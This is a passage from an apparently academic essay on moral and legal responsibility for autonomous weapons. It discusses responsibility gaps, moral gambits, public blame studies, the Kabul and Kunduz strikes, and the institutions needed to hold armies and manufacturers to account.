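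Statements like Türkiye's can also affect how the law develops. Just Security's *Expert Backgrounder* explains that the Group's agreed conclusions are not binding, but could form the basis of a treaty or become customary law. A rule becomes customary law only if states follow it because they believe the law requires it. A state that has formally denied any such belief makes it harder for others to claim later that the Group's text records a shared legal duty.

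### The November mandate

The treaty's Review Conference ended in the early hours of 21 November 2026. Most countries wanted a binding agreement, but the United States and Russia opposed one, according to the Swiss broadcaster RTS, cited in Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. Some delegations objected to a mandate to "negotiate" an instrument, so the conference agreed that the experts would "develop" one over two years.

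The experts can also recommend the instrument's legal form, including whether it should become a binding protocol, A News reports. The ICRC, which wants some of these weapons prohibited, regretted that the conference had not agreed to negotiate a binding instrument immediately. It pointed out that 163 states in a General Assembly committee had called for negotiations the month before.

Designers who start work on a munition now may therefore finish it before they know whether the UN text will bind the army that buys it. An army can rewrite a training course or a launch form in a few weeks, but some design choices would be expensive to change later. A munition built without a two-way radio can't send its operator an image, and reviewers can't examine training data that the engineers didn't keep.

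## What the properties cannot secure

Suppose every test shows that the munition stays within its domain, that the officer understands it and can stop it in time, and that a sealed record links each strike to the people whose decisions led to it. The army might then claim that a person will always be to blame when the munition kills someone it shouldn't, and that the moral case against it no longer holds. Some critics think the army would be expecting too much of design. Others think there was never a responsibility gap for design to close, or that having no one to blame was never the main thing wrong with these weapons.

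### Wrongdoing under full control

Control doesn't stop people from using a system unethically, so Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues treat it as one design aim among several, alongside the protection of human rights. A commander who wanted to drive farmers out of a district could set the munition's target type to tractors. The moral domain should rule this out, but the army writes the domain, and a senior enough commander can have it rewritten. The officers would then know what the munition was going to do and could stop it at any time.

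One reply is that the wrongdoer can at least be identified, which matters a good deal. With a badly designed weapon, the commander could blame the software for the dead farmers and nobody could prove otherwise. With this one, the record would contain the new target list and the name of the person who approved it. The Delft team also expects such links to make people think harder before they decide.

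But people can know who gave an order and still do nothing about it. Schieman discusses the American firebombing of Japanese cities in the Second World War, which General Curtis LeMay commanded and Robert McNamara helped to plan. Nobody prosecuted them. In a 2003 documentary, McNamara recalled LeMay saying that they would all have faced prosecution as war criminals if they had lost, and said he thought LeMay was right.

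Schieman wonders what difference robotic bombers would have made. They would probably have left fewer people in a position to object. He also describes how Justin Watt, a young American private in Iraq, learned that soldiers from his unit had raped a fourteen-year-old girl and murdered her and her family. Watt reported them while still serving, armed, alongside the killers. A munition will never report a crime as Watt did. Its log can partly replace a witness, but the log may belong to the people who gave the order.

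Suppose attacking the tractors without autonomous weapons would take 60 soldiers, each with a 5% chance of reporting the crime. If they decided independently, the chance that at least one would report it would be 1 − 0.95^60, or about 95%. If one officer could carry out the same attack with 20 munitions, the chance would be 5%. The real difference is probably smaller, because soldiers in a unit influence each other, and Watt's battalion commander reacted angrily to his report. Designers could add back some potential witnesses by requiring people outside the commander's unit to approve any change to the target list.

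### The moral gambit

Even honest officers can't foresee everything the munition will do. The philosophers Mariarosaria Taddeo and Alexander Blanchard borrow a United Nations report's example of a drone that maps a network of tunnels. However reliable the drone is, its operators can't predict what it will do, because they don't know what is in the tunnels. Freezing a weapon's software doesn't remove this kind of unpredictability, because it comes from the surroundings.

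Taddeo and Blanchard think people can still take responsibility for such a weapon by making what they call a "moral gambit". Someone who designs or uses the weapon knows it may do something nobody foresaw, hopes it won't, and agrees beforehand to take the blame if it does. Nobody can order a person to make the gambit, and it doesn't come automatically with a rank. The person must be free to decide against using the weapon, and must accept any blame as a judgement of their own character.

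Other writers have suggested holding senior officials responsible simply because of their office. Taddeo and Blanchard reject this because it would assign responsibility in name only and could create scapegoats. They also argue that the army has a duty to buy software whose workings people can interpret, ensure that decision-makers have a high level of technical understanding, audit the weapon and its acquisition and use, and have a process for correcting mistakes.

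Signing a launch form doesn't make an officer blameworthy, and accepting responsibility may not either. If two officers launched identical munitions with the same information and each killed a farmer, it would be odd to blame only the one who had accepted responsibility. Both chose to risk someone else's life, and they seem blameworthy because of that choice. Acceptance makes more sense as a condition for being allowed to launch, since officers shouldn't take that risk unless they are willing to take the blame.

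Taddeo and Blanchard allow the gambit only for non-lethal autonomous weapons. They define a non-lethal weapon by its purpose, which is to incapacitate people without killing or permanently injuring them, or to disable equipment. Such a weapon may still kill by accident, and the army must first reduce that risk as far as possible. With a lethal weapon, they argue, the person making the gambit bets with other people's lives, which is wrong however willing that person is to take the blame.

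For civilians, Taddeo and Blanchard's argument rests on the principle of distinction, which a weapon violates if nobody can predict whom it will attack. The argument about soldiers is more complicated, because many philosophers think soldiers give up their right not to be killed. Taddeo and Blanchard accept this for the sake of argument, but say soldiers give up the right on the understanding that neither side will kill wantonly or carelessly. A soldier killed because a weapon did something unintended has died as the result of a lost bet, which that understanding doesn't cover.

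This argument seems to prove too much. Artillery shells that land wide also kill soldiers whom nobody aimed at, and few people think this breaks the terms on which soldiers fight. A munition with frozen software and a measured error rate might be more predictable than an artillery barrage. The argument is stronger when applied to weapons that adapt in use, which Taddeo and Blanchard particularly have in mind.

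The munition is also hard to classify as lethal or non-lethal. An army could call it non-lethal because its target is a vehicle, but by that reasoning almost every anti-tank weapon would be non-lethal. An officer who knows that a crew is inside and that the warhead will probably kill them can hardly claim that the purpose is only to damage equipment. If the munition is therefore lethal, Taddeo and Blanchard would forbid the gambit except against unoccupied targets, such as an unmanned radar.

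### Whether there is a gap at all

*Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025), a chapter in a Cambridge University Press handbook, argues that Matthias and Sparrow require too much control for moral responsibility. On its account, people are responsible for a result if they helped to cause it, weighed the decision for themselves, and knew or should have known what might follow. They don't need to control events once they are under way.

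The chapter's main example is a driver with epilepsy who has a seizure at the wheel and injures a cyclist. The driver couldn't steer during the seizure, but knew that one might happen and chose to drive anyway. In the same way, a commander who deploys an autonomous weapon doesn't know when or where it will kill civilians, but knows, or should have found out, that it might.

The example still relies on control, because the driver had control when deciding whether to drive. Like the tracing condition, it moves the important moment earlier. Responsibility then depends on how much the person could foresee at that moment, and the Cambridge chapter accepts that a gap may remain if the consequences were unforeseeable.

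Whether a consequence counts as foreseeable depends on how we describe it. Any commander can foresee that a weapon might kill civilians, since that is true of almost every weapon, but not that it will hit a particular harvester at 09:11. A reasonable standard would be somewhere in between and would require people to know enough about the size and kind of the risk to judge whether it is worth taking. If a driver's last seizure was ten years ago and a doctor has said it is safe to drive, an accident looks more like bad luck than a moral failing.

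By that standard, much of the harm from the munition is foreseeable. In the fields where scouts had seen armour, about 11% of its detections were wrong. If an army launched 50 munitions in such conditions and each attacked the first vehicle it classified as armour, the army should expect about five wrong strikes. If the errors were independent, the chance of no wrong strikes would be below 1%. The commander couldn't claim to be surprised by some wrong strikes. A responsibility gap is more likely when the munition fails in a way that no careful test would have revealed.

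Schieman reaches a similar conclusion from military practice. Sparrow holds that we can't blame anyone else for what an autonomous agent does for its own ends. Schieman replies that soldiers fight for the ends of a political community, so by that standard no soldier has ever acted autonomously. Soldiers and their commanders have always shared responsibility for killing.

He supports this with the case of Steven Green, a central figure in the murders that Watt reported. Before the murders, Green said four times during a screening by the army's combat stress team that he wanted to kill Iraqis, and he told his battalion commander something similar. His leaders kept him on duty. Schieman thinks they share the blame, because they should have known that Green couldn't be trusted to distinguish fighters from civilians. The law has a similar standard, which holds commanders responsible for what they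 should have known as well as what they did know. It is named after Tomoyuki Yamashita, a Japanese general executed for failing to prevent atrocities by his troops in the Philippines.

Schieman's precedent for weapons is Captor, an American naval mine from the late 1970s that launched a torpedo when it detected the sound of a Soviet submarine. The mine had no understanding of war, but commanders could control the risk to merchant ships by choosing where and when to lay it. He compares more sophisticated weapons to teenagers, whom the law allows to do some adult things but not others. Commanders should similarly let a weapon do less than it appears able to do, and anyone who wants to delegate a decision to it should have to justify doing so.

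Green's leaders had overwhelming evidence that he was dangerous. A commander whose munition has passed every test may have had no warning at all, so the comparison works best for commanders who ignore warnings. Schieman admits that new weapons will increase the burdens of foresight and competence. He answers the complaint that this is unfair to commanders with "so much the worse for fairness." But Sparrow's whole objection was that blaming commanders would be unfair, and Schieman's answer doesn't show that they deserve the blame.

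Finding one blameworthy person may not close the gap, either. *Responsibility Gaps* defines a gap as a mismatch between how much responsibility leading theories let us assign and how much strong intuitions call for. If the manager, the commander and the officer in the harvester strike each made only a modest mistake, their combined blame may seem too small for the driver's death. The Cambridge chapter, by contrast, holds that identifying one responsible person is enough to refute the claim of a gap.

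Our intuitions about the right amount of blame may be unreliable, though. A driver who glances at the radio is equally careless whether or not a child steps into the road, but we want to blame the driver much more if the child dies. Some of the apparent shortfall in blame may come from reacting to the size of the harm instead of the seriousness of the fault. Design can reduce the rest by giving people better information, because an officer who ignores a clear warning about harvesters is more to blame than one who never received it.

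### Dignity and weapons that target people

A responsibility gap might also matter less than Sparrow believed. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* argues that we can often achieve two purposes of holding people responsible, preventing further harm and affirming the victim's worth, without blaming anyone. Engineers can correct faulty software whether or not anyone deserves punishment, and a funeral can honour a dead soldier.

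The argument about prevention works better for software than for people. Engineers could add harvesters to the training images, but if nobody blamed the manager who left them out to meet a deadline, the next manager would have less reason to wait. The funeral can express respect for the dead soldier, but it can't show that the people who killed him respected him.

Other critics think a weapon can violate dignity even if somebody is fully to blame for its actions. Elvira Rosert and Frank Sauer, for example, have argued for prohibiting autonomous weapons on the ground of human dignity. A soldier can recognise the target as a person and decide not to fire, but a machine that compares sensor data with a stored profile can't. On this view, the machine therefore wrongs even an enemy whom the law permits it to kill. Good design may ensure that somebody takes responsibility for the death, as Sparrow's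 idea of respect required, but the dignity argument also requires somebody to have considered the person who was going to die.

Better software doesn't weaken this argument, but the argument may condemn far more than autonomous weapons. The crews who burned Japanese cities didn't consider their victims as individuals, and gunners often fire at soldiers they can't see. Defenders of the argument could accept that some of those attacks also violated the victims' dignity. They could also point to a real difference, though one of degree: a gunner at least chooses a particular trench at a particular moment, while the officer using the munition chooses only a category and an area.

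Another reply is that prohibiting autonomous weapons to protect dignity might lead to more civilian deaths. In an invented example, attacks in which a person approves each target kill ten civilians, and similar attacks by autonomous weapons kill six. Anyone who would still prohibit the autonomous weapons has to explain why the manner of killing matters more than four lives. Schieman thinks these weapons might make war more humane, but says this is far from certain. If they kill more civilians, protecting dignity and saving lives will not conflict.

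The ICRC's proposal to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people could leave the loitering munition legal because it targets vehicles, even though it kills tank crews. This distinction is hard to justify on grounds of dignity alone, since nobody considers the three people in the tank individually either.

The practical case for the distinction is stronger. A tank is military by nature, while a person may be fighting one minute and surrendering or badly wounded the next. Such changes are much harder for software to recognise than the shape of a vehicle. However, a prohibition based on this difficulty would become harder to defend if the software improved, so supporters of a permanent ban probably need the dignity argument as well.

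Schieman doubts that a ban would work, because civilian industries are developing the same technologies, such as computer vision for cars. But states agreed to ban chemical weapons even though the civilian chemical industry uses many of the substances needed to make them. A ban can make a weapon rarer and give soldiers a reason to refuse to use it, even if some states cheat. Verification may be the more serious difficulty, since a software update could remove a weapon's need for approval before each strike.

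### Whom people actually blame

Even if a weapon's design makes someone fit to be blamed for the harm it causes, the public may not blame that person. The philosopher John Danaher has argued that harm makes people want to punish a culpable wrongdoer. If robots cause more harm and nobody deserves the blame, that desire will have no proper target, which he calls a "retribution gap". People might then punish scapegoats or lose trust in the law. *Debunking (the) Retribution (Gap)* questions whether people ought to have retribution just because they want it, but the desire could cause trouble even if it isn't justified.

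In *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions*, Kneer and Christen (2024) tested these reactions with a version of Sparrow's case. They recruited 398 people online in the United States, Japan and Germany, and kept 307 after excluding those who failed an attention test, answered too fast or weren't native speakers. Participants read about a general who sends an aircraft to attack a metal factory, but the pilot instead bombs a column of surrendering soldiers. For some, the pilot was an experienced human called Woods, and for the rest it was EMEX2, an AI system "fully capable of taking its own decisions".

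Participants rated the bombing as about equally wrong in both versions. They then rated the moral responsibility of the pilot and the general on a scale from 1 to 7. The table gives the differences between the two versions in standard deviations, a measure of how much individual ratings vary. By convention, 0.5 is a medium effect and 0.8 a large one.

| Country | Participants | How much less responsible the machine pilot was than the human pilot | How much more responsible the general was after sending the machine |
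| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| United States | 103 | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Japan | 87 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| Germany | 117 | 1.22 | 0.73 |

Participants blamed the machine, though less than the human pilot. Its average blame rating was above the midpoint of the scale overall and in both the United States and Germany, but didn't differ significantly from the midpoint in Japan. Sparrow had expected people to resist the idea of a morally responsible machine, but these participants mostly didn't.

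Participants held the general more responsible for sending the machine, EMEX2, than for sending Woods, although Kneer and Christen write at one point that people partly excuse commanders who work with a machine instead of a human. The humans were partly excused only in the sense that the general who sent EMEX2 received less blame than Woods did for the same bombing. The average rating for pilot and general together didn't differ significantly between the human and machine versions. Some of the blame that Woods would have received therefore seems to have gone to the general, and much of the rest to the machine.

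One scenario can't show how people would react to every weapon. EMEX2 is much more like the robot in Sparrow's thought experiment than a munition that matches shapes, which participants might blame less. All three countries are also rich, industrialised democracies. Kneer and Christen don't know why people blamed the machine. Participants may have believed it had intentions, or used the language of blame as a convenient way to think about a complicated system.

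The higher blame ratings for the general are partly encouraging for designers who want to keep blame with people. Participants seem to have thought that he was more responsible because he sent a machine. But if he had taken every reasonable precaution, the extra blame would be unfair, and he would be in the moral crumple zone. A record of what he knew could protect him as well as incriminate him.

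People's tendency to blame the machine is more worrying, because an army or manufacturer could exploit it. After a munition wrongly strikes a harvester, a spokesperson could say that it "decided" to attack and leave out the human decisions behind the strike. Armies that want to keep responsibility with people should avoid giving weapons human names or describing them as decision-makers, although Kneer and Christen didn't test whether this would help. Researchers could test whether a record of the human decisions changes whom people blame by showing them the harvester case with and without it. If participants blamed the munition equally in both versions, explicit links to those decisions would still help investigators, but they wouldn't be enough to change public opinion.

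## Why accountability also needs institutions

The record of the harvester strike leads back to a manager, a commander and an officer. The driver's family can do little with that record unless somebody has the power to obtain it and make those people explain themselves.

In 2007, Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration, defined accountability as an actor's duty to answer to a forum. He wrote that the actor "may" face consequences, so a court that hears an officer's explanation and acquits the officer has still held them to account.

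Given this definition, the argument that design is not enough is short:

1. People are accountable for an attack only if they must explain it to a forum that can question them, judge them and impose consequences.
2. The design of a weapon can supply information about the attack and identify the people whose decisions led to it.
3. The design of a weapon cannot create a forum, give it access to the information or give it powers.
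4. Therefore, design alone cannot make anyone accountable for an attack.

Designers are most likely to dispute premise 3. Arkin's responsibility advisor notifies military lawyers and international authorities when two people override the governor, and the sealed code that Gubrud and Altmann propose would show an outside organisation that a record exists. Both features would help a forum do its work, but only if the organisation exists and acts on what it receives, and the army has to hand over the record when asked.

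How much good records help depends on how many strikes a forum examines. Suppose an army makes 100 wrong strikes, half of them leave a usable record, and a forum with real powers examines one strike in ten, chosen at random. The forum will have usable records for about five strikes. Perfect recorders would raise this to ten. With the original recorders, a forum that examined every strike would have usable records for 50.

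Bovens distinguishes five kinds of accountability, each with its own forum. The table applies them to the harvester strike:

| Kind | Who would answer | To whom | What could obstruct it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Political | The defence minister | Parliament | Members may not have access to classified records |
| Legal | The officer, the commander or the state | A court | The army holds the evidence, and the strike may have been lawful |
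| Administrative | The ministry | An auditor, inspector or ombudsman | The inspector may work for the same ministry |
| Professional | The engineers and lawyers | A professional body | Their work is secret, and codes of conduct may be weak |
| Social | The army and the manufacturer | Journalists, campaigners and the public | Nobody has to answer their questions |

Bovens doubts that social accountability fully counts as accountability, because the public usually can't impose a formal sanction. The engineers work between the market, the state and science, and no single forum clearly covers them. The manager who approved the training images to meet a deadline may answer only to an employer who wanted the munition delivered on time.

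### The Kabul drone strike

On 29 August 2021 an American drone fired a missile at a white Toyota in Kabul and killed ten civilians, including seven children. The weapon was not autonomous, because people chose the target. The strike is still a useful test of the argument because investigators had hours of video and could identify who made the decisions, as good design is supposed to ensure.

General Kenneth McKenzie, the head of Central Command, described the strike at a briefing (U.S. Central Command, 2021). Three days before the strike, an attack at the airport had killed 13 American service members and more than 100 civilians, and his staff had since received over 60 pieces of intelligence about further threats. As many as six drones were watching a compound linked to the Islamic State when the Toyota stopped there. The strike team followed the car for about eight hours and saw men load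 it with what the team took for explosives. But the driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for a California-based aid group, according to Human Rights Watch (2021).

McKenzie said that the strike was not rushed, but also that his forces had no time to study the target's normal pattern of life. He opened an investigation within 24 hours. By 17 September it had concluded that the strike was a mistake, and he called himself "fully responsible" for it.

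Defence Secretary Lloyd Austin then asked the secretary of the Air Force to assign a senior officer to review the case, a Pentagon spokesman said the following week. The job went to Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force's inspector general. According to the Pentagon's *Investigation into 29 Aug CIVCAS in Afghanistan* (2021), Said interviewed 29 people under oath, 22 of them directly involved in the strike, and reconstructed the events without relying on earlier reviews.

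Said found no violation of the law of war and no criminal negligence. Roll Call's *Pentagon investigator finds no crime in Kabul drone strike* (2021) quotes him describing an "aggregate process breakdown" involving many people. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that the teams supporting the strike cell could add context only through a secure chat. The video showed evidence of a child at the compound two minutes before the launch, although Said noted that he found it by studying the footage carefully, without the pressure of the moment. He recommended a procedure to reduce confirmation bias, better information sharing and better checks for civilians.

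Said left decisions about any lesser discipline to the commanders. Austin asked McKenzie and General Richard Clarke, the head of Special Operations Command, for recommendations. On 13 December the Pentagon announced that both had recommended procedural changes, most of them classified, but that neither had recommended punishing anyone. Austin accepted their recommendations. More than three months after the strike, the department had still not settled payments to the family.

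There was some accountability here by Bovens's definition. Twenty-two people had to explain themselves under oath to an investigator whose independence the Pentagon stressed, and who could have opened another inquiry if he had found misconduct. He may also have been right that no individual's fault was serious enough to prosecute, so the lack of punishment doesn't by itself show that the process failed.

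The process was weakest in deciding on discipline. McKenzie had accepted full responsibility for the strike, and he was then one of two people who advised on whether to discipline anyone for it. Austin could have rejected the advice, but he headed the department whose conduct was in question. Nobody outside that department had both the full evidence and the power to impose a penalty.

The public received much less information than Said did. His report is classified, but Central Command later released 66 partly redacted pages of its own investigation in response to a freedom of information request, according to the Washington Examiner's *New documents show US knew botched Afghan strike killed civilians within hours*. One person told investigators that they learned there had been civilians in the courtyard about 25 minutes after the strike. McKenzie said Central Command publicly acknowledged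 possible civilian casualties about six hours after the strike. But on 1 September the country's most senior officer, General Mark Milley, still called the strike "righteous".

A display that drew attention to people in the courtyard, or a faster link than a chat window, could have given the team a reason to wait, and the family might have survived. But no change to the design of the drone or its displays would have given Ahmadi's relatives the right to question McKenzie, or taken the decision about discipline away from him.

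### The Kunduz hospital

An earlier mistake by the American armed forces had a different result. On 3 October 2015, one of their gunships attacked a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, in northern Afghanistan, and killed 42 people. Central Command published a redacted report the following April, which found that some of those involved had violated the rules of engagement and the law of war, though not intentionally. Sixteen service members, including a general, faced administrative or disciplinary measures such as suspension, reprimand or removal from command, but none faced criminal charges.

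The public therefore learned more about Kunduz than about Kabul, and some careers suffered after Kunduz. This shows that a military can publish much of an investigation and penalise people for mistakes that it doesn't regard as crimes. The commanders may not have been too lenient after Kabul, since the investigators reached different conclusions about the law in the two cases. People aimed the weapon in both, so its degree of autonomy can't explain why the responses differed.

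After the attack on its hospital in Kunduz, Médecins Sans Frontières asked for an independent inquiry by the International Humanitarian Fact-Finding Commission, a standing body that can investigate violations of the law of war. The commission needed the consent of the United States and Afghanistan, and never received it. Médecins Sans Frontières knew when and where the attack happened and which army was responsible, but it could not make that army answer to any outside body.

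An army that is responsible for investigating itself may also never open an investigation. Human Rights Watch points to a special operations unit's 2019 strike in Baghuz, Syria, which The New York Times, not the Defense Department, brought to light.

### The designers' reply

Designers can reply that they always meant "design" to cover more than hardware and software. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci include failures of accountability among their four responsibility gaps, and have argued that companies, societies and states, as well as operators, can exercise meaningful human control. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues apply explicit links to policymakers and engineers. If design has this wider meaning, premise 3 is false, because people can also design courts and inspectorates.

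That fairly describes what the designers intend, but their four properties specify very little about institutions. The moral operational design domain requires people to decide where the munition ought to be used, but does not specify who must approve their decision. The ability and authority property comes closer because it requires an organisation to match responsibilities to people who can carry them out, but an army can do that without letting any outsider check.

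The property of explicit links does not specify who must be able to identify the decisions behind an outcome, though it ought to be the most helpful property for accountability. An army could meet the requirement with an excellent log that only its own officers may open. Designers could have every log entry name the body entitled to see it. They would then at least discover during development if no such body existed.

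Merel Noorman and Deborah Johnson, who study the ethics of technology, argue that people settle who is responsible for a robot as they develop and introduce it, by negotiating which tasks to delegate and who will answer for them. The robot's autonomy doesn't determine this. A responsibility gap is then the result of choices that people could have made differently. But the result will depend on who takes part in the negotiation. The army, the ministry and the manufacturer will negotiate over the munition, but a junior officer probably won't be included, and the farmers won't even know about the negotiation.

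### Three gaps and three layers

In *Comprehensive Human Oversight over Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Verdiesen (2024) proposes adding human oversight to meaningful human control. Verdiesen worked for the Royal Netherlands Army during the research and developed the framework with Santoni de Sio and Virginia Dignum, who supervised the work.

The thesis gives three reasons why control is not enough. The word "control" means different things in different fields, writers on autonomous weapons have not agreed on a usable version, and control normally requires the power to cause or prevent an outcome, which people lose once they launch the weapon. The last reason applies to some weapons more than others. The officer can abort the munition's attack for most of its flight, but not in the final seconds or if the radio link fails.

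The framework identifies three gaps in accountability:

- **Technical:** nobody can retrieve information about what the machine did, so its operators can't explain it.
- **Socio-technical:** the information exists, but the operators lack the skill, knowledge or motivation to interpret it.
- **Governance:** no institution makes operators, commanders and engineers explain themselves, even if they could.

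The log closes most of the technical gap for the munition, and training could close much of the socio-technical gap, but the governance gap would remain. That gap harms the officer as well as the victims. Without a proper inquiry into the manager's and the commander's decisions, the officer may become a "moral crumple zone", taking the blame for a failure he or she had little control over.

Each gap belongs to a layer of the framework, and each layer has stages before, during and after the use of a weapon. The table shows how the Dutch armed forces filled the resulting nine places when the researchers examined them:

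| Layer | Before | During | After |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Governance | A mandate from the UN or NATO | The military's own targeting process | An evaluation for parliament, and sometimes another five years later |
| Socio-technical | Rules of engagement, command relationships and area limits | A controller who can direct the release of a weapon | A report on each use of a weapon, which goes through the military police to the public prosecutor |
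| Technical | A setting for how freely the weapon may fire | Guidance in some missiles, but no feedback in most weapons | An assessment of the damage |

The report to the prosecutor is an important safeguard because the commander in the harvester case would have to send an account of the strike to a legal authority outside the chain of command. The prosecutor would still depend on the army for most of the evidence.

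For autonomous weapons, two places in the middle column lack an adequate mechanism. In the socio-technical layer, people set the weapon's goal but have no continuing control over the actions it takes to achieve it. In the governance layer, no independent institution oversees the weapon while it is in use. The targeting process involves careful decisions, but the armed forces run it themselves.

The researchers suggest filling these places with a monitoring process, a better mechanism for operators or a technical control over the weapon's goal, and leave the details to later work. An independent monitor would be the hardest to arrange, because the munition flies for only 30 minutes, its targets are secret, and a monitor who could stop an attack would in effect join the chain of command. A monitor who only watched the officer's screen and later testified about what it showed would be more practical,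 although an army might not accept even that.

The framework also shows that the findings of a national review often fail to affect the next mission mandate, because the UN or NATO writes the mandate while each country conducts its own review. A Dutch inquiry might conclude that nobody should use the munition during the harvest, and the next coalition mandate might not mention that conclusion.

### Giving people roles

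An institution can hold people to account for their duties only if it has decided what those duties are. Miller (2025), in *Collective Moral Responsibility, Institutionalisation and Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems (LAWS)*, explains how an organisation can create them. He distinguishes moral responsibility from institutional responsibility, which people have because of their role. An army can attach duties to a role by design, and somebody who accepts the role may then acquire a new moral duty.

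Miller gives the example of a drone strike on a man laying a roadside bomb. A soldier reports the man, analysts study the video, a commander orders the attack and an operator fires. Miller regards the killing as a joint action for which they are jointly responsible, and each also has individual duties. The analysts, for example, ought to judge independently and resist relying too much on software. The operator ought not to fire if the attack would be unlawful, even if the commander has ordered it.

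On Miller's view, when many people contribute to a wrongful killing, they may be jointly responsible for it, though that doesn't make them all guilty of a crime. The people involved in Kabul may therefore share responsibility for the deaths, even though Said's finding of an "aggregate process breakdown" sounds as if only the process failed. So an investigator shouldn't stop after finding that no single person's mistake was enough to cause the deaths.

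The army could create such a role for the munition by naming a tester to check that the tests cover every season. The role would be worthless if the tester had no authority to refuse to release the software, because the tester would then take the blame for a deadline that somebody else had set.

Miller thinks people in military roles should answer for their failures through discipline, civil costs or criminal penalties. He also suggests there may be grounds for holding a unit or institution liable as a body. This would help in cases like Kabul, where the faults lay in how people worked together as well as in what each of them did. But in most armies senior officers define the roles and judge whether their subordinates have performed them, so a commander who assigned too many munitions to one officer is unlikely to have written a rule against it.

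Miller assumes that lethal weapons are morally unacceptable if nobody can override them, so the example munition is harder to justify once its abort command stops working. His scheme of roles can't help the officer during those last seconds, so the army has to assign the duty earlier, to whoever decides how late an abort must still work.

### Dividing up the consequences

Smith (2022), in *Resolving responsibility gaps for lethal autonomous weapon systems*, argues that institutions should decide how to distribute several kinds of consequence rather than treat responsibility as a yes-or-no question. A manufacturer might have to compensate the victims, a commander might lose a promotion, and other people might face prosecution or public criticism.

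Smith borrows from the political philosopher John Rawls, who held that institutions should be responsible for economic justice because individuals can't achieve it through private choices. Smith gives three reasons for treating autonomous weapons similarly. First, it is unfair to expect one commander to supervise a machine that processes data faster than a person can. Second, weapons and doctrine shape what soldiers can see and do, so it makes little sense to judge the soldiers without judging the institutions that equipped them. Third, some values, such as lawful authority for a war or a nation's apology for a wrong, can exist only through institutions.

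Smith uses Rawls's veil of ignorance to find a fair distribution, asking people to imagine choosing the rules without knowing which position they will occupy. Someone who knew they would be a general or an executive might protect generals and executives. Someone who might be the young lieutenant who launches the weapon would want the people who bought it, tested it and wrote the doctrine to face consequences as well. But they wouldn't excuse the lieutenant altogether, because they might instead be one of those other people and have to answer for the lieutenant's choices.

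Smith, who has taught military ethics to American naval officers, also describes simulations that defence consultants use to test tactics. These simulations indirectly influence what the armed forces buy, but they include no civilians. The consultants can leave the laws of war to somebody else, while a new lieutenant has to follow those laws with the equipment that results. The munition's tests left out harvesters in a similar way, but a consultant is even further from the eventual strike than an engineer.

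This proposal extends accountability to contractors, civilian leaders and the defence bureaucracy, but American law gives contractors considerable protection. In *Boyle v. United Technologies*, a 1988 case about a military helicopter, the Supreme Court held that a manufacturer can escape liability for a design defect if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the manufacturer warned the government of dangers known only to the manufacturer. If such a defence applied to the munition, liability might depend on whether the manufacturer had told the army about the missing harvesters. A warning would help protect the manufacturer, but it would also show that the army had known.

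This approach addresses how to distribute burdens fairly rather than who deserves blame, so Smith's claim that it dissolves the responsibility gap is not quite accurate. A fair system might take away a commander's promotion without showing that the commander deserved blame, and the grieving relatives Sparrow describes wanted someone who was blameworthy. Smith could reply that a fair distribution of burdens is the most anyone can ask for when a disaster has many causes.

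A greater difficulty is that the people Smith places behind the veil might occupy any position in the system that produces and uses the weapon, but the farmer has no position in it. If they had to consider that they might turn out to be the farmer, they would probably demand more than a fair division of penalties among officers and contractors. They would want compensation, an explanation, and a forum that the army didn't control.

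### Learning from operations

*A Socio-Technical Feedback Loop for Responsible Military AI Life-Cycles*, by Heijnen, Schoonderwoerd and colleagues at the Dutch research organisation TNO, focuses more on how institutions can correct a weapon over its whole life. It describes four connected loops: governance, design, development and operation. Laws and policies guide the designers, the design guides the developers, and their work shapes what happens in the field. Experience from the field then feeds back and may lead to new training, a new design or even new rules.

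They illustrate this with a base that terrorists attack with car bombs. The commander has installed rapid-fire guns that can stop a vehicle near the gate when a human guard gives the order. Legal reviewers examine the guns before anyone uses them, and their findings affect the operator's display and what the guns do if they fail. Once the guns are in service, the army monitors incidents. If the guards often mistook delivery vans for car bombs, the army could retrain the guards, change the display or reconsider the rules for firing.

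The same loops would apply to the harvester strike. Developers would add harvest images, designers might extend the time during which a strike can be aborted, and the ministry might define how recent surveillance must be. The proposal also warns against leaving moral choices to developers by accident. If nobody has specified the confidence level required before the munition attacks, a programmer will have to choose one.

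The scheme is designed so that each group's duties depend on the methods an organisation chooses, rather than being fixed in advance. People who develop a method must communicate its strengths and limits, and people who choose to use it are accountable for the effects. This flexibility suits a process that covers many kinds of system, but the scheme doesn't specify the forum to which those people are accountable. If the ministry both chooses the methods and judges the results, it is accountable mainly to itself.

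Heijnen and colleagues acknowledge that participants may lack time or money, or may stay away so that nobody can use their presence to legitimise the project. They add that the process needs openness and cooperation, which are rare in practice. They hope to learn how to include groups that militaries don't usually consult, such as citizens of the area where a mission takes place. The secrecy of the munition's targeting rules would make this especially difficult.

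The Kabul strike shows that an organisation can learn from a mistake without holding anyone to account for it. Austin accepted changes to procedure, and some of them may have prevented later deaths. Learning and accountability can conflict, because people who fear punishment have a reason to hide their mistakes. After aircraft accidents, the US Air Force therefore keeps its confidential safety investigation separate from the inquiry whose report it can publish. An army could do the same for autonomous weapons. Engineers would speak freely to one group of investigators, while another group, with the power to demand records, would establish who had to answer for the harm.

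### Paying for lawful harm

Said concluded that nobody had broken the law in the Kabul strike, which left Ahmadi's family without an obvious legal claim. States must make reparation for violations of international law, but they don't generally owe anything for a lawful attack that kills civilians by mistake. The payments under discussion were *ex gratia*, meaning the government offered them without accepting a legal duty to pay.

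The American law professor Rebecca Crootof has proposed "war torts" to deal with this. A tort is a wrong for which the law requires compensation, whether or not it is also a crime. Crootof first developed the idea for autonomous weapons, which might do something that would be a war crime if a person had intended it. She later extended it to other civilian harm in war, including harm from lawful attacks. The state would owe compensation, and victims would not have to prove that any particular person was at fault.

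The state would then answer to the victims through a court, a tribunal or a claims commission. This avoids the problem of many hands, because the farmer's family would only need to show whose munition it was and what harm it did.

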